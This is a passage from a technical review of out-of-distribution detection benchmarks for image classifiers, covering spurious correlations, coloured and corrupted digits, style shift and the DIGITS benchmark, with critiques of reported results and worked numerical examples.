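Ming and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sets of photographs. The first is Waterbirds, the pictures of land and water birds that Kirichenko and colleagues also used. Here $r$ is the share of each kind of bird that appears on its usual background, so at 0.5 the background is unrelated to the kind of bird. The spurious OOD images are landscapes and water scenes without birds. The second is CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the classifier separates grey from non-grey hair. In the main version, 82.9% of the grey-haired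 people are men and 82.9% of the others are women, and the spurious OOD images show bald men. The table again gives FPR95 and AUROC for the energy score.

| Training set | Spurious OOD | iSUN | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, r = 0.5 | 59.9% / 0.885 | 19.7% / 0.919 | 22.6% / 0.908 | 15.3% / 0.957 |
| Birds, r = 0.7 | 74.2% / 0.810 | 43.2% / 0.918 | 43.3% / 0.901 | 25.5% / 0.956 |
| Birds, r = 0.9 | 74.4% / 0.798 | 57.4% / 0.825 | 52.7% / 0.846 | 43.9% / 0.933 |
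| Faces, r ≈ 0.7 | 70.2% / 0.833 | 15.3% / 0.974 | 15.5% / 0.976 | 5.4% / 0.989 |
| Faces, r ≈ 0.8 | 71.3% / 0.820 | 17.4% / 0.970 | 18.9% / 0.969 | 5.6% / 0.986 |

In all three datasets and at every value of $r$, OOD images in a familiar setting were harder to detect than other OOD images, so this part of the pattern carried over completely. The classifier's answers also fit the proposed mechanism. It labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty landscapes as land birds, compared with about half by guessing. It also labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired, but this is weaker evidence because bald men are often old enough to resemble grey-haired people in other ways.

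The effect of $r$ itself carried over less well. For spurious OOD images, FPR95 on birds rose by 14 points between $r = 0.5$ and $r = 0.7$, which is less than twice the standard error, and then stayed level. On faces it changed by one point. At $r = 0.5$, when the background had no link to the label, the detector already accepted 60% of the empty scenes, compared with 5.4% for digits. Most of the difficulty with the bird photographs must therefore have a cause other than the correlation.

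The design of the OOD sets may partly explain this. A 7 on red contains a new object, whereas a landscape without a bird contains no object, and a bald man lacks the feature the classifier was trained to classify. The digit equivalent of an empty landscape would be a plain red square. Ming and colleagues illustrate their definition with a boat on water, which would have been closer to the digit test.

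On birds, FPR95 rose most sharply for the images that share no background with the training set. It went from 19.7% to 57.4% on iSUN, so shared backgrounds can't explain the rise. FPR95 more than doubled between $r = 0.5$ and $r = 0.7$ while AUROC barely moved (0.919 and 0.918), which suggests that the lowest ID scores changed. Birds on unusual backgrounds become rarer as $r$ rises, and the classifier probably becomes less confident about them. The threshold must then drop, so more OOD images of every kind pass it. Reporting the ID scores separately for birds on usual and unusual backgrounds would test this.

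### Other scores and other training methods

Ming and colleagues also compared five detector scores at a high setting of $r$ for each dataset. ODIN slightly alters the image and rescales the logits before computing the softmax score. The Gram score measures whether features inside the network activate together as they do for training images. The table gives FPR95 for spurious OOD images.

| Score | Digits, r = 0.45 | Birds, r = 0.7 | Faces, r ≈ 0.8 |
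|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 43.0% | 74.7% | 83.7% |
| ODIN | 38.1% | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| Energy | 30.5% | 74.2% | 71.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 15.0% | 69.4% | 78.8% |
| Gram | 4.3% | 58.3% | 81.2% |

On digits, the two scores that use features nearly solve the problem. This agrees with the retraining results for dominoes, where the features often contained information that the output did not use. The two scores also do very well on photographs in an unfamiliar setting, with average FPR95 values between 0.7% and 3.1%, but they still accept most of the empty landscapes and bald men. From the digit test alone, one would wrongly conclude that the Gram score handles familiar backgrounds.

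Training methods that aim for stable predictors helped little. Ming and colleagues tried five of them on birds and faces, including invariant risk minimization. Group distributionally robust optimization, which trains on whichever combination of label and setting currently has the highest error, did best on both. It lowered FPR95 from 74.2% to 70.8% on birds and from 71.3% to 68.8% on faces, but both gains are smaller than the variation between runs. We would expect this from the argument about the direction $p$, though differences this small could also mean that the methods are simply weak.

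Later work has treated the problem as real and unsolved. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) argues that it matters in practice because anomalies and ordinary inputs tend to come from the same surroundings in deployment. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement* (2025) compares detectors under spurious correlation and proposes one that adjusts each class's representative point in feature space to reduce the influence of spurious features. Regmi's *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2026) finds that most research still tests easier cases.

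### Three ways to label a coloured digit

Ming and colleagues call an image OOD only if its true label is absent from training. They treat changes in appearance as a generalization problem, in which the classifier is expected to label the image correctly anyway. Their classifier distinguishes 0s from 1s, so a 7 on a red background is OOD, but a 1 on an unusual colour is not.

In *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023) use a different argument to reach a similar rule. They distinguish the training distribution from the intended distribution, which covers everything the classifier is meant to handle. If the training photographs show birds sitting in trees, a bird sitting on snow is outside the training distribution but still within the intended one, so a detector should accept it.

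Kaur and colleagues' digit test, Mix-MNIST, combines two coloured versions of MNIST. MNIST-M, which blends the digits into patches of colour photographs, supplies 60,000 images, or 96.77% of the training set. The other 3.23% come from BC-MNIST, in which both digit and background have plain colours. The classifier is about equally accurate on the two (90% and 91%), so they count BC-MNIST as ID despite its rarity. Existing detectors nevertheless gave BC-MNIST images more OOD-like scores than the test set as a whole. Such scores would be right for a detector that measures how common an image is, but because these images count as ID, each one it rejects is a false alarm.

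Kaur and colleagues' own detector for digits separates the digit from its background, converts it to black and white, and compares its shape with one reference image for each of the ten digits. It rejected only 2.95% of the BC-MNIST images, which is reassuring but not surprising, because the conversion removes the colour before the comparison. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the detector does not distinguish the rare images from the rest. Kaur and colleagues also interpret an AUROC below 0.5 this way, but a value below 0.5 means that the detector does distinguish them, by scoring the rare images as more typical than the others, although this is harmless here.

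Ignoring colour and texture made the detector less accurate when Fashion-MNIST was the OOD set. Its AUROC was 0.843, against 0.860 for the Mahalanobis score, and its FPR95 was 55%, against 43%.

On Ming and colleagues' photographs, Kaur and colleagues used a network that labels each pixel as bird or background, or as a part of the face. FPR95 fell to 1.0% on the empty landscapes and 25.6% on the bald men. These figures show how much it helps to look only at the relevant part of the image. They can't be compared fairly with the five scores above, because the new detector uses a network trained to find birds, and the OOD images are the ones without birds.

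*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) uses the opposite rule. Its training set contains all ten digits, each always in its own colour. In its OOD images, the colours are exchanged so that each digit appears in a colour that belonged to another. Only the pairing of digit and colour is new, so this is a compositional novelty like the mismatched dominoes.

The three rules fit into the two-by-two table at the start of this report, as long as "new colour" includes a colour that is new for the digit it appears with.

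| | Familiar colour | New colour |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar digit** | ID under all three rules | Karzanov and Detyniecki: OOD; Ming and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues: ID |
| **New digit** | Ming and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues: OOD | Ming and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues: OOD |

Karzanov and Detyniecki have no new digits for the bottom row, but they count unfamiliar dog breeds as OOD in another test. So the disagreement is only about the top right cell.

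Suppose that every 0 in the training data was red and every 1 was green, and that a detector now receives a red 1. It gives the image a score of 0.6, below its threshold of 0.9, and flags it. Under Karzanov and Detyniecki's rule this is a correct detection. Under the other two it is a false alarm. A second detector that scores the image at 0.95 and accepts it is wrong on the first benchmark and right on the others. (BC-MNIST is a milder case than this, because its digits did occur in training, if rarely.)

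As with flipped digits, whether a detector should flag a digit on a coloured background depends on the application. A machine that reads postcodes should accept a 1 on a red background. But if a warehouse prints each product number on a label of a fixed colour, a 1 on a red label may be a misprint that somebody needs to see.

### What the 2026 colour test measures

Karzanov and Detyniecki's method, GCOS, trains a classifier with artificial outliers. For each class, it finds directions in feature space along which the training images hardly vary. It creates an outlier by starting at the class mean and moving along one of these directions until the Mahalanobis distance is between the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out ID images, so the outlier is unusual but not extreme. An extra term in the training loss pushes the outliers' energy scores away from those of real images. At test time, GCOS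 uses the ordinary energy score as its detector.

The table compares it with some alternatives on coloured digits. VOS also generates outliers in feature space, but samples them from the tails of a Gaussian fitted to each class. NCIS generates them using a diffusion model. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from the main directions of variation in the training data.

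| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| GCOS, main result | 0.995 | 1.0% |
| NCIS | 0.967 | 24.5% |
| ViM | 0.965 | 19.3% |
| VOS | 0.947 | 18.5% |
| GCOS, mean of five runs | 0.929 | 23.5% |
| Maximum softmax | 0.921 | 21.1% |
| Energy, no outliers in training | 0.856 | 32.5% |

The paper's main result and its five-run mean lead to different conclusions. The five AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.030, so the main result of 0.995 is about 2.2 standard deviations above their mean. In a set of five numbers, none can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, so the main result can't be one of those five runs. Judged by its mean, GCOS still improves on a classifier trained without outliers, but it falls behind NCIS, ViM and VOS. Those three have no five-run figures, and their reported results may also be unusually high or low. Showing that GCOS is the best detector of exchanged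 colours would therefore require repeated runs of all the methods.

A simplified ten-class network illustrates what these numbers measure. The digit and the colour each add some amount to the logit of its own class. These two amounts always sum to 10, and an unknown symbol, such as a letter, adds nothing. The table shows the maximum softmax probability.

| What the network uses | Familiar digit, own colour | Unknown symbol, familiar colour | Familiar digit, another digit's colour |
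|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 0.9996 | 0.10 | 0.9996 |
| Colour only | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| Both equally | 0.9996 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The third column corresponds to Ming and colleagues' test and the last to Karzanov and Detyniecki's, and progress on one test can mean getting worse at the other. A network that uses only the digit, the goal of research on spurious correlation, detects every unknown symbol and none of the exchanged colours. The network that uses both cues detects the exchanged colours easily, because the two cues point to different classes and split the probability between them, but it is only slightly less confident about the unknown symbol than about an ordinary digit.

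GCOS probably pushes the network to use both digit shape and colour. If every 3 in the training set has the same colour, colour is one of the directions in which the 3s hardly vary, so the method may place artificial outliers in that direction. Those outliers would help on this benchmark but cause false alarms on one that follows Kaur and colleagues' rule.

Karzanov and Detyniecki summarise GCOS by its average AUROC over four datasets, 0.935, against 0.920 for NCIS. Their five-run means average 0.914. The four-dataset average combines the exchanged colours with unfamiliar dog breeds, damaged industrial products and eye diseases absent from training. A classifier that rightly ignored colour would score lower on the exchanged colours, and this would lower the average just as a failure to detect OOD images would.

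## Familiar digits in a new style

The coloured-digit benchmarks differed on one case, a familiar digit with an unfamiliar appearance. Three other tests focus on that case. MNIST-C corrupts the image, an experiment with DiagViB-6 changes properties such as hue and position one after another, and the DIGITS benchmark brings in digits from other sources. These changes are all covariate shifts because the correct label stays the same.

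### Fifteen corruptions

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applies 15 corruptions to the MNIST test images. Four are geometric (shear, scale, rotate and translate), two add noise (shot and impulse noise), and two blur the image (glass and motion blur). The other seven brighten the image; add fog, spatter, a dotted line or a zigzag; invert a vertical stripe; or reduce the digit to its outline with the Canny edge detector.

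They chose these corruptions from 31 candidates. Each had to lower the accuracy of existing networks, leave the digit readable to a person, be plausible in practice and overlap little with the others. They also made each corruption severe enough to cause errors, so the size of the drop in accuracy partly reflects their choice. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network and a capsule network, both trained on clean digits. A capsule network explicitly represents the parts of an object and their positions.

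| Corruption | Convolutional network | Capsule network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Shot noise | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 19.7% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 16.3% |
| Stripe | 91.5% | 30.3% |
| Canny edges | 67.2% | 78.5% |
| Translate | 56.3% | 63.7% |

The convolutional network averages 90.7% accuracy over the 15 corruptions, with an error rate about twelve times its rate on clean digits. Translation and Canny edges account for more than half of those errors. The capsule network is slightly more accurate on clean digits but misreads four out of five brightened ones. According to Mu and Gilmer, a person could easily read most of the digits the convolutional network gets wrong, but the corruption may have obscured the labels of the others.

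Training on a single corruption raised accuracy on that corruption above 98.5%. Training on 30 of the 31 candidate corruptions helped much less on the one left out, raising average accuracy from 90.4% to 91.7%. On the stripe corruption, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 75.4%. Mu and Gilmer conclude that the benchmark loses its meaning if models train on its corruptions. The same caution applies to a detector tuned on the corruptions it will be tested on.

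MNIST-C was built to test classification, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists it among the synthetic datasets for detection research. The dataset labels only the digit, so anyone who uses it for detection has to decide whether a detector should flag a 7 with fog added.

The name "MNIST-C" is also ambiguous. *RECAP* (2026) uses it for a different set, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, a similar test for photographs, to MNIST at five severities each. That version includes snow and frost but not translated digits, which were the hardest for the convolutional network in the original. Results on such small images should not stand in for results on photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which introduced ImageNet-C, found that corruption tests on 32 by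 32 pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

### Changing hue, texture, lightness and position

DiagViB-6 turns MNIST digits into 256-by-256-pixel colour images and lets researchers set the texture, size, position, lightness and colour separately. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to test anomaly detectors. One digit is normal and all others are anomalies. The detector trains only on the normal digit, in two environments (versions of the data) that differ in every factor.

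The first test set keeps the original appearance. The second changes the hue, and each later set adds one more change: texture in the third, lightness in the fourth, and position in the fifth. Size is not part of this sequence.

Carvalho and colleagues report that detection of unfamiliar digits gets worse as the changes accumulate, but their MNIST table can't be right, because every number in it matches their table for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. It also includes results for CFA, a detector that they say they could not get to work on DiagViB-6. Their results for Fashion-MNIST, where the same changes are applied to images of clothing, do not have this problem. The table below gives the Fashion-MNIST AUROCs, first for the original detector and then with the invariance method described later.

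| Detector | Original look | + hue | + texture | + lightness | + position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.752 / 0.733 | 0.530 / 0.601 | 0.526 / 0.566 | 0.526 / 0.562 | 0.516 / 0.546 |
| Reverse distillation | 0.737 / 0.740 | 0.660 / 0.689 | 0.655 / 0.683 | 0.582 / 0.615 | 0.543 / 0.564 |
| CSI | 0.691 / 0.681 | 0.629 / 0.661 | 0.571 / 0.639 | 0.550 / 0.611 | 0.542 / 0.599 |
| Red PANDA | 0.729 / 0.715 | 0.693 / 0.690 | 0.672 / 0.681 | 0.637 / 0.661 | 0.614 / 0.642 |
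| MeanShift | 0.751 / 0.764 | 0.701 / 0.742 | 0.692 / 0.739 | 0.670 / 0.720 | 0.643 / 0.703 |
| Average | 0.732 / 0.727 | 0.643 / 0.677 | 0.623 / 0.662 | 0.593 / 0.634 | 0.572 / 0.611 |

STFPM and reverse distillation compare the features of a fixed network with those of a second network trained to reproduce them on normal images. The other three methods score an image by how close its features are to those of normal training images.

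Normal and anomalous images in one test set share the same changes. If a new hue lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, so the falling values mean that the detectors became worse at telling the classes apart. Efe and Temizel found this kind of failure in CSAD. A detector might also flag nearly every restyled normal image at a threshold set on the original images, but AUROC within one test set can't show that.

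### What the invariance method recovers

Carvalho and colleagues want features that ignore the environment but keep whatever distinguishes normal images from anomalies. In their example, a point $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ is normal if $x_1 = x_2$, and $x_3$ is the environment. The right features are $(x_1, x_2)$. Keeping only $x_1$ also ignores the environment, but it gives the normal point (1, 1, 1) and the anomaly (1, 2, 1) the same value. Keeping all three coordinates preserves the difference but lets changes in $x_3$ affect the detector.

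Their method, partial conditional invariant regularization (PCIR), adds a penalty to a detector's training loss:

$$\Omega = \sum_{e \neq e'} \text{MMD}\big(p(Z \mid W=0, E=e),\; p(Z \mid W=0, E=e')\big)$$

Here $Z$ is the feature vector, $W=0$ means that the image is normal, and $E$ is the environment. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) maps two sets of samples into another space and measures the distance between their averages there. With a suitable mapping, this distance is zero only when the two distributions match. The penalty therefore pushes the network to give normal images similar features in both environments.

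A network could also reduce the penalty to zero by giving every image the same features. Carvalho and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell as they increased the penalty's weight. The penalty applies only to normal images, because the training data contain no anomalies. The researchers conjecture that penalizing only normal images is enough when an image's style doesn't depend on whether it is anomalous.

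With all four changes in place, PCIR raised the average AUROC from 0.572 to 0.611, recovering about a quarter of the loss they had caused. MeanShift recovered more than half of its loss and STFPM about an eighth. On images in the original style, three of the five detectors got slightly worse, although the paper describes improvements there across most methods.

The method did better on Waterbirds, the bird photographs from the previous section. With water birds as the normal class, the average AUROC of six detectors fell from 0.702 on land backgrounds to 0.650 on water backgrounds, and PCIR raised the water figure to 0.717. However, the training data contained 184 birds on water backgrounds, labelled as a separate environment, so the penalty had matched the two backgrounds directly. On Fashion-MNIST, the test images differed from both training environments, which is closer to what a deployed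 detector would face. *Anomaly Detection Under Distribution Shift* (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) describes the same problem for photographs with new lighting, poses or backgrounds.

### Why the order of the changes matters

The average drops most, by 0.089, after the first change, which is to hue. Changing texture as well lowers it by a further 0.019. These drops don't establish that hue matters most or that texture hardly matters, because the design never changes texture while leaving hue alone. STFPM is already at 0.530 after the change of hue, so texture could lower it by only another 0.03 before it reached chance, even if changing texture alone would lower it much more.

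In an invented example, a detector's AUROC is 0.75 on the original images, 0.53 with a new hue, 0.54 with a new texture and 0.52 with both. If the experimenter changes the hue first, hue seems to lower AUROC by 0.22 and texture by 0.01. If the experimenter changes the texture first, texture seems to lower it by 0.21 and hue by 0.02.

A full factorial design tests every combination, which for four factors that are each either original or changed means $2^4 = 16$ test sets. The effect of hue is then the average difference it makes over the eight settings of the other three factors. The design also measures interactions, meaning how much the effect of one factor depends on another. If $A_{ht}$ is the AUROC with hue and texture changed (1) or unchanged (0), their interaction, with the other two factors at their original settings, is

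$$(A_{11} - A_{01}) - (A_{10} - A_{00})$$

In the example, this is $(0.52 - 0.54) - (0.53 - 0.75) = 0.20$. The large positive value means the two changes together do much less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

Since a program generates the images, the 11 additional test sets would take little effort to make and require no new training. Even with five test sets, the number already used, changing one factor at a time would show the effect of each factor by itself, though not how the factors interact. Neither design makes the sizes of the changes comparable. If the change of hue were small and the change of position large, the difference between their effects would reflect the experimenter's settings more than the factors themselves.

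### The DIGITS benchmark

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) object that most benchmarks either leave out restyled images of known classes or treat them as OOD. A full-spectrum detector must accept these images while still flagging new classes. Their digit benchmark, DIGITS, has four categories.

| Category | Datasets | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training ID | MNIST: 60,000 training and 10,000 test images | Accept |
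| Covariate-shifted ID | SVHN (26,032 images) and USPS (9,298) | Accept |
| Near-OOD | notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Flag |
| Far-OOD | Textures, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and Places365 (scenes) | Flag |

USPS contains handwritten digits from American mail. The near-OOD sets share MNIST's plain background, so a detector that responds mostly to appearance will score notMNIST letters as more in-distribution than house numbers.

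The energy score failed in this way. With only MNIST digits as ID, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.88 against notMNIST and above 0.99 against each of the other OOD sets. (The table's energy and Mahalanobis columns may be swapped, but both scores reached these levels.) With SVHN and USPS added to the ID set, its AUROC was 0.255 against notMNIST and 0.376 against Fashion-MNIST, far below chance. FPR95 was 99.99% and 99.98%, respectively. To accept 95% of the ID images, the threshold had to be low enough to accept most SVHN house numbers, and almost every notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST image scored above it.

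We can estimate how badly the energy score ranked the restyled digits. SVHN and USPS make up 78% of the ID test images. If the AUROC treats all ID images equally, it is a weighted average:

$$0.255 = 0.22 \times A_{\text{MNIST}} + 0.78 \times A_{\text{restyled}}$$

For $A_{\text{MNIST}}$ between 0.88 and 1, $A_{\text{restyled}}$ is between about 0.04 and 0.08. So a random restyled digit looked more familiar than a random notMNIST image less than one time in twelve. House numbers make up 57% of the ID images, so DIGITS largely tests whether a detector accepts house numbers.

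Yang and colleagues conclude that scores based on the classifier's output rely too heavily on covariate shift. But the small network, LeNet-5, may be unable to classify many of the house numbers correctly after training only on light digits against a dark background, in which case low confidence would be appropriate. Separate results for the house numbers it classified correctly and those it misclassified would help decide between these explanations.

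### Dividing out the style

Their own detector, SEM, is meant to remove style from the score. It assumes that an image's features consist of a semantic part $x_s$ and a style part $x_n$, and that the two are independent:

$$p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$$

Dividing by the density of the style then leaves the density of the semantic part. SEM computes its score in four steps:

1. Take the features from the top of the network, reduce them to at most 50 dimensions, and fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training images, with one component per class. This gives $p(x)$.
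2. Take the output of the first convolutional layer, which consists of several filtered versions of the image, called channels. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each channel over all positions. This discards where things are and keeps overall properties such as brightness and contrast.
3. Fit a second mixture, with three components, to these means and standard deviations. This gives $p(x_n)$.
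4. Subtract the logarithms: $\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$.

Before the final mixtures are fitted, the network is trained for another ten epochs with an extra loss term. This term makes the style statistics of ordinary training images more probable and those of artificially altered images less probable. One way to make the altered images is to blend two training images.

In the invented example below, "full style" means that $\log p(x)$ contains all of $\log p(x_n)$, as SEM assumes. In the last column, $\log p(x)$ contains only a fifth of $\log p(x_n)$, because the upper layers have discarded most of the style.

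| Image | $\log p(x_s)$ | $\log p(x_n)$ | SEM, full style | SEM, one fifth of the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | −10 | −5 | −10 | −6 |
| House number | −10 | −45 | −10 | 26 |
| notMNIST letter | −30 | −5 | −30 | −26 |
| Photograph of a cat | −30 | −45 | −30 | 6 |

If the assumption holds, both digits score −10 and both OOD images score −30. If the top features contain only a fifth of the style, SEM subtracts too much, and an unfamiliar style raises the score. The letter is still easy to flag, but the cat scores higher than an MNIST digit. A network that is good at ignoring style would therefore make SEM worse at rejecting photographs.

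### Does the style cancel?

The independence assumption looks doubtful even within MNIST, because a channel's average brightness depends partly on the digit. Dividing by the density of these averages therefore removes some information about the digit along with the style.

If style cancelled completely, house numbers and USPS digits would get about the same scores as MNIST digits, and adding them to the ID set would barely change the AUROC. SEM's AUROC stayed high against notMNIST, going from 0.995 to 0.967, but it dropped from 0.942 to 0.693 against CIFAR-10 and from 0.950 to 0.802 against Fashion-MNIST. The exact figures are uncertain because the averages in the table of MNIST-only results do not match its rows, but the last two drops are too large for style to have cancelled completely.

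Yang and colleagues also tested the parts of the score separately.

| Score on DIGITS | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| $\log p(x)$ alone | 0.873 | 0.608 |
| Style statistics alone | 0.703 | 0.726 |
| SEM | 0.885 | 0.697 |

Dividing by the style density adds only 0.012 on near-OOD images, so most of SEM's advantage there over the Mahalanobis score (0.698) must come from the mixture model for the top features and from the additional training. On far-OOD images the division adds 0.089, but the style statistics that SEM is meant to remove perform better alone than the full SEM score.

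The details of the fit affect the results about as much as the division does. Changing the number of mixture components lowered the far-OOD AUROC to between 0.602 and 0.649. Without the additional training, SEM's AUROC was only 0.830 on near-OOD images and 0.567 on far-OOD images. Ten more epochs with the ordinary classification loss accounted for more than half of the improvement on each.

### From digits to objects and X-rays

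Yang and colleagues built two more full-spectrum benchmarks. OBJECTS uses CIFAR-10 for training. A detector should accept corrupted CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, and flag CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near-OOD. COVID uses chest X-rays from one Spanish image bank for training. A detector should accept chest X-rays from two other sources, and flag bone X-rays and CT scans as near-OOD. The table gives average AUROCs.

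| Benchmark and OOD images | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS, near | 0.316 | 0.698 | 0.885 |
| DIGITS, far | 0.542 | 0.675 | 0.697 |
| OBJECTS, near | 0.659 | 0.725 | 0.757 |
| OBJECTS, far | 0.670 | 0.744 | 0.784 |
| COVID, near | 0.455 | 0.800 | 0.972 |
| COVID, far | 0.532 | 0.824 | 0.817 |

On near-OOD images, SEM's lead over the Mahalanobis score is 0.19 for digits and 0.17 for X-rays, but only 0.03 for objects. SEM's FPR95 on near-OOD objects is 86.8%, worse than the energy score's 82.7%. The energy score fails badly on DIGITS but less severely on OBJECTS, where its AUROC stays above chance.

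Yang and colleagues suggest that complex photographs force a network to learn more about meaning, which leaves less style to cancel. This fits the last column of the invented example, but they did not measure how much style each network's features contain. The X-ray result resembles the digit result, but it rests on only 375 restyled images from the two other sources, all of patients with COVID-19.

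OBJECTS may also contain contradictory labels, because TinyImageNet shares some classes with CIFAR-10. Unless someone removed those images, a detector must accept a frog from the ImageNet selection but flag one from TinyImageNet, which is a reduced version of ImageNet. Some of the difficulty of OBJECTS would then come from its labels. DIGITS avoids this problem because its near-OOD sets contain letters and clothing.

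### Accept, flag, or flag only the errors

Yang and colleagues want detectors to accept covariate-shifted images because a model should keep working beyond its training data. On DIGITS, a detector is therefore wrong to flag a legible house number as out-of-distribution.

BROAD takes the opposite position, and its main test requires a detector to flag corrupted images whether or not the classifier gets them right. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) introduce it in *Expecting The Unexpected* as a test of five kinds of shift from ImageNet, including corrupted photographs, computer-generated images and images that show several known classes. They argue that flagging such images can be easier than making a classifier robust to them, and that a user may want to know that an image is synthetic even if the classifier labels it correctly.

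The choice of position affects which detector looks best. With a vision transformer as the classifier, a Mahalanobis score averaged over all layers was the best individual detector of corruptions, with an AUROC of 0.956 against 0.838 for the energy score. For new classes, the energy score did better, with 0.955 against 0.892.

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should flag an image only if the deployed classifier gets it wrong. This is close to the out-of-model-scope rule described earlier for four-digit numbers, but they apply it systematically to covariate shift. Real classifiers read some restyled images correctly and misread others, so under this rule a detector should neither accept them all nor flag them all. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of known classes, a standard ResNet-50 was right 36.2% of the time, and CLIP,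 a model trained on images and their captions, was right 60.6% of the time.

In their results, detection also appears to get worse as the classifier improves if all renditions count as OOD. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the softmax score accepted 71.6% of the renditions with ResNet-50 and 92.3% with CLIP. With a larger CLIP model, which classified 87.7% of the renditions correctly, it accepted 96.1%.

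Guille-Escuret and colleagues see less conflict between flagging every corrupted image and flagging only errors. They also tested error detection on corrupted images and found that the detectors' relative performance was much the same as in the main test. They infer that users may not have to sacrifice one aim for the other. But the error-detection test compares misclassified corrupted images with correctly classified ordinary ones. It leaves out corrupted images that the classifier gets right, where the two aims call for different decisions, so it doesn't penalize a detector for flagging every corrupted image.

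### Three scores for the same digits

Translated digits from MNIST-C show how much the rule matters. The convolutional network read 56.33% of them correctly, or about 5,633 out of 10,000, and misread the other 4,367. Suppose a detector flags 60% of the misread digits and 10% of the correctly read ones (both figures are invented). It would flag 2,620 + 563 = 3,183 images. The table shows the share of correct decisions under each rule for this detector, for one that flags every image, and for one that flags none.

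| Detector | Accept all | Flag all | Flag only errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 60% of misread and 10% of correctly read digits | 68% | 32% | 77% |
| Flags nothing | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 44% |

Only the last rule rewards a detector for separating the digits the network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. A perfect detector would let through 4,367 wrong answers under the first rule and discard 5,633 right ones under the second. Averly and Chao's rule therefore seems the most sensible of the three for a system whose answers nobody checks.

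Under this rule, the correct decisions depend on the classifier. For brightened digits, a detector that flags nothing would be right 97% of the time with the convolutional network and 20% of the time with the capsule network. Under the other two rules, it would score 100% and 0% with either network. A benchmark that uses this rule therefore can't come with a fixed list of images to flag, and its results can't be compared unless researchers report which classifier they used.

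## Photographs with familiar parts in new combinations

Swapping two digits in a DigitAnatomy grid creates a new combination of familiar parts and changes nothing else in the image. Photographs aren't divided into cells that can be swapped, so a researcher who wants a cup with its handle in the wrong place must find or generate one, or settle for two kinds of object that share most of their parts. Detection is also harder in photographs because the detector must first identify and locate the parts.

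Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. (They are a different group from the one that introduced the energy score.) Their detector, CoOD, scores an object's parts and how they fit together, and they built two tests of compositional novelty to accompany it.

### Scoring an object part by part

CoOD requires no training of its own. It uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches a piece of text, and it works in four steps:

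1. A language model lists the visible parts of each known class, usually four to six. A cup has a rim, a body, a handle and a base. The instructions remove words such as "left" and "top", to which CLIP responds poorly, so the list doesn't say how the parts fit together.
2. A technique called Grad-CAM marks the regions of the image that most affect its match with each part's name. CoOD zooms in on the object, blurs everything except one part at a time, and computes CLIP's features for the result.
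3. The component shift score (CSS) measures whether each part looks as it should.
4. The compositional consistency score (CCS) measures whether the parts are arranged as they are in training images.

The first score is

$$\text{CSS}(x) = \max_y \; P(y\mid x)\,\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{p} P(p\mid x_{yp})$$

where $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of class $y$ given the whole image, $n_y$ is the number of parts in that class, and $x_{yp}$ is the image with everything except part $p$ blurred.

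For the second score, CoOD picks a few patches from each part and pairs them with similar patches in a reference image of the same class. It then finds the shift, rotation, stretch or skew $M$ that best lines up the pairs, and keeps the reference image that lines up most closely. With $K$ as the set of pairs, $e$ as a patch's position and $z$ as its features,

$$\text{CCS}(x) = \max_y \; \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in K} e^{-\lVert M(e_i)-e_j\rVert^2}\,\langle z_i, z_j\rangle$$

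A pair counts for less if its patches look different or don't line up. The final score is $\text{CSS} + \alpha\,\text{CCS}$, and a higher value means a more familiar image.

In an invented example, CLIP classifies each of three cups as a cup with probability 0.9. The first cup is ordinary, the second has a tap in place of its handle, and the third has its own handle mounted on the inside. CLIP recognises each normal part with probability 0.8 but classifies the tap as a handle with probability 0.1. Matched patches have a similarity of 0.9, except for the tap's, which have 0.5. The misplaced handle's patches are two units from their normal positions. With four patches per part and $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are as follows.

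| Cup | CSS | CCS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| Tap in place of the handle | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Handle on the inside | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1.06 |

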